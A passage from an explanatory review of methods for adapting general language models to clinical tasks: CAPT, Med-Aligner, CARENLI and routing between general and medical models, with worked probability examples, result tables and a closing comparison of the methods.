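One of the team's examples is a plan for monitoring a patient after surgery on a blood-vessel graft in the forearm. The new model alone would have mentioned cardiac symptoms, but CAPT changed this to perfusion, meaning blood flow. The probabilities below are invented, with α = 1.

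| Next word | New model | Older clinical model | Its base model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cardiac | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.92 − 0.69 = −1.61 |
| perfusion | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.39 + 1.10 = −0.29 |

The new model gives "cardiac" a higher probability than "perfusion". In the older model, clinical training tripled the probability of "perfusion" and halved that of "cardiac". Applying the same changes to the new model's probabilities makes "perfusion" the more likely word.

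The team applied CAPT to Qwen3 30B, using Me-LLaMA 13B as the older clinical model and Llama 2 13B as its base model. The table gives accuracy for the first three tasks and, for the other three, the percentage of texts that a grading model rated free of risk.

| Task | Me-LLaMA | Qwen3 | Qwen3 with CAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 53.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Naming the specialty of a note | 21.0 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
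| Labelling follow-up needs in discharge summaries | 78.5 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| Writing a treatment plan after a procedure | 45.8 | 63.3 | 70.8 |
| Writing the conclusion of a radiology report | 35.0 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| Summarising a hospital stay | 14.1 | 30.0 | 31.0 |

CAPT did better than Qwen3 alone on four of these six measures, and on eight of the study's twelve. With only 100 or 200 test items per task, several of the score differences could be due to chance. The added difference also reflects instruction training as well as clinical training, because the version of Me-LLaMA used had instruction training and the base model did not.

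CAPT mostly changed the wording of clinical decisions and notes, and had little effect on basic medical terms. It did correct one causal claim. In a plan for a woman recovering from a caesarean section, Qwen3 wrote that early walking would reduce the risk of infection, and CAPT correctly changed this to blood clots. A model could make that correction by knowing which words usually go together. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test general or causal reasoning, so it isn't clear whether adding an older model's preferences interferes with the new model's longer reasoning.

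### Correcting the finished answer

Med-Aligner is a separate model with 2 billion parameters that revises a general model's answers. In *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios*, Meng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained it on 267,524 anonymised records from 21 hospital departments, with examples of preferred and non-preferred answers. It learns the changes that turn a weaker answer into a better one. Because it needs only the text of the answer, it also works with closed models such as GPT-4.

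Adding Med-Aligner to eight models raised average helpfulness scores by 27% to 41% on three medical datasets, and harmlessness scores by 11% and 17% on two others. Honesty scores rose by a median of only 1.7%, and GPT-4's rose by 0.1%.

These scores come from other models trained on human preferences, so they may partly reflect how familiar the style is. Meng and colleagues use a separate corrector partly because fine-tuning might impair reasoning, but they do not report reasoning scores from before and after correction.

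Even when the general model reasons correctly, a small corrector can make its answer wrong. For example, the model might correctly advise treating the thyroid of the woman with aching thighs, but a corrector that has mostly learned what doctors usually do might change this to stopping her statin. Developers should therefore count how many correct answers the corrector makes wrong, as well as how many wrong ones it fixes.

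### A separate procedure for each kind of inference

CARENLI is the only one of these methods with a direct before-and-after test of causal reasoning. Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, designed it for the four kinds of clinical reasoning in their earlier benchmark, *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. It uses general models in four roles:

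1. A planner decides which kind of reasoning the question needs.
2. A solver follows written instructions for that kind.
3. A verifier checks the facts and the steps.
4. A refiner makes small corrections.

The causal solver has to look for evidence of what the treatment changed. It checks whether the treatment came first, whether there is a comparison group, and whether anything else explains the result. For the benchmark's question about a wound cream, it should find that every wound received the cream, so there are no untreated wounds for comparison.

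The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the causal questions.

| Model | Ordinary step-by-step prompt | CARENLI | CARENLI, told the kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 60.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.7 | 60.0 | 75.0 |

Gains of 19 to 30 points are large, but there were only 20 causal questions, written from the same templates as the original benchmark. The solver's prompt also contains the principle that each question tests, so the results show that models can apply a causal rule when the prompt supplies it. That is useful in a hospital but easier than finding the rule unaided.

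Some of the gain may also come from the labels. The solver's instructions count an unsupported causal claim as a "contradiction", the doubtful label from the original benchmark, but one of the team's examples gives "neutral" as the right answer for such a claim.

The planner mistakenly sent nearly a quarter of the questions about risk, and a fifth of those about conflicting evidence, to the causal solver. On questions that combined a drug, its dose and the patient, DeepSeek-R1 scored 48% with its own planner and 90% when it was told the type of question.

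The final check, by the refiner, didn't raise any model's accuracy on any kind of question in the detailed results, although Jullien and colleagues say it corrected many errors about evidence. On risk questions whose kind was already known, it halved the scores of three models, taking DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to 50%. A fault in the software or the scoring might have caused such exact halving, but a developer should still measure accuracy before and after each step. All the questions were clinical, so the study doesn't show how CARENLI affects reasoning in other subjects.

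### Routing between a general and a medical model

Another option is to keep a general model and a medical one, and have a router choose between them. The router estimates how likely each model is to answer correctly and chooses the medical one if

p_medical − p_general > λ(c_medical − c_general)

where c is the cost of an answer and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to save money.

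Suppose half the questions need causal reasoning and half need knowledge of hospital records. The general model gets 80% of the causal questions right and 60% of the record questions, and the medical model gets 65% and 75%. Each scores 70% overall. A router that sent every question to the better model for its kind would score 77.5%, and one that sent a fifth of each kind to the wrong model would score 74.5%. If it sent half of each kind to the wrong model, it would score 70%, the same as either model alone.

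Many clinical questions need both abilities. A router might send the case of the woman with aching thighs to the medical model because it mentions a statin, although the hard part is working out the cause of her pain.

*MedRouter* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate system, in which a router selects one or more of six medical models and a small general model reads their responses and writes the final answer. Across eight sets of medical questions, MedRouter averaged 45.9% with Qwen3.5 2B writing the answers, compared with 37.1% for Qwen3.5 2B alone. Choosing the best medical model separately for each set gave an average of 43.6%.

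A router that always picked a medical model with the correct answer, when there was one, would have scored 64.3%. That figure overstates the possible gain, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If six models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶).

The router first learned which models answered each training question correctly. It then learned from a reward that compares the general model's answers with and without the medical models' advice:

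reward = (1 if right with advice) − ½ (1 if right without it)

The reward is 1 when advice corrects a wrong answer and −0.5 when it makes a correct answer wrong. Training with this reward alone was more likely to produce a router that kept choosing the same few models.

Cao and colleagues compared routing with retraining for another general model, Gemma 4 E2B. Fine-tuning it on medical questions cut its MedQA score from 63.0% to 50.4%, while MedRouter raised it to 74.3%. But MedRouter's advice came from medically trained models, so the result is better evidence for keeping the general model unchanged than for avoiding medical training altogether. All eight sets of questions were medical, so the comparison doesn't show how either method affects performance outside medicine.

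Routers can also use too little or too much computation for a problem. *MTRouter* (2026) warns that commercial routers may underestimate the difficulty of unfamiliar subjects and rely too much on cheap models. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) tested routers that decide when a reasoning problem needs a procedure that uses more computation. One router raised the share of problems solved from 56.3% to 73.8%, but used almost four times as many tokens. It chose too little computation for 18.0% of the problems and too much for 33.3%.

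### Reasons to retrain anyway

Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from sending patient records to an outside company, so it may need a model that runs on its own computers, usually a small one. Steering can work in this setting, and Tripathi and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics card. But CAPT must keep three models in memory, and routing needs at least two. One small model that has already learned the hospital's tasks is simpler to run and check.

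Retraining also makes sense for languages with little medical text. Retrieval can supply a national guideline that the model has never seen, which steering can't, but the model still has to understand the passage and answer in that language. In the Brazilian study by Abonizio and colleagues, training on rewritten guidelines greatly improved answers to open-ended questions about them, although it lowered other scores. Steering may also work less well in these languages. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qwen2.5 7B with steering scored 95.0 on logic problems in English but 65.3 in low-resource languages, where fine-tuning reached 70.1.

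Retraining can be expensive. Me-LLaMA's continued pretraining used 129 billion tokens and 160 high-end processors. But most of the cost of retraining comes at the start, while a system like CARENLI makes several model calls for every question. If fine-tuning a small model cost $5,000 and saved one cent per answer, it would pay for itself after 500,000 answers. A busy hospital group might reach that number quickly, but a better model might come out before a single clinic did.

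The last reason is that general training data contains few clinical notes because of privacy, so a general model may not know a hospital's abbreviations or forms. Google's new MedGemma improved at reading laboratory reports only after training on them. In the CAPT study, Me-LLaMA, a much older model than Qwen3, labelled follow-up needs with 78.5% accuracy, against 54.0% for Qwen3. However, Qwen3 did better on a measure that weights rare and common labels equally, so Me-LLaMA's advantage may have come mainly from the common ones.

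### The methods compared

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Known effect on general or causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | The input | Separate tests for each model and task | Raised some clinical scores and lowered others |
| Steering (MEDASSESS-X) | Activations, for every answer | Access to the model's activations, with correct and incorrect examples | Not measured, but similar steering by Liu cost 7.0 points outside medicine |
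| Gated steering | Activations, when a detector fires | The same access, paired examples and detectors | Not measured, though answers to simple record questions barely changed |
| Differences in output scores (CAPT) | The choice of each token | An older clinical model, its base, and the new model's token probabilities | Not measured |
| Correction model (Med-Aligner) | The finished answer | A trained corrector | Not measured |
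| Separate solvers (CARENLI) | The instructions and order of steps | A written procedure for each kind of question, and several model calls | Causal scores rose by 19 to 30 points on 20 clinical questions, with no test outside medicine |
| Routing (MedRouter) | Which models contribute to the answer | Several models and questions with known answers | Not measured |
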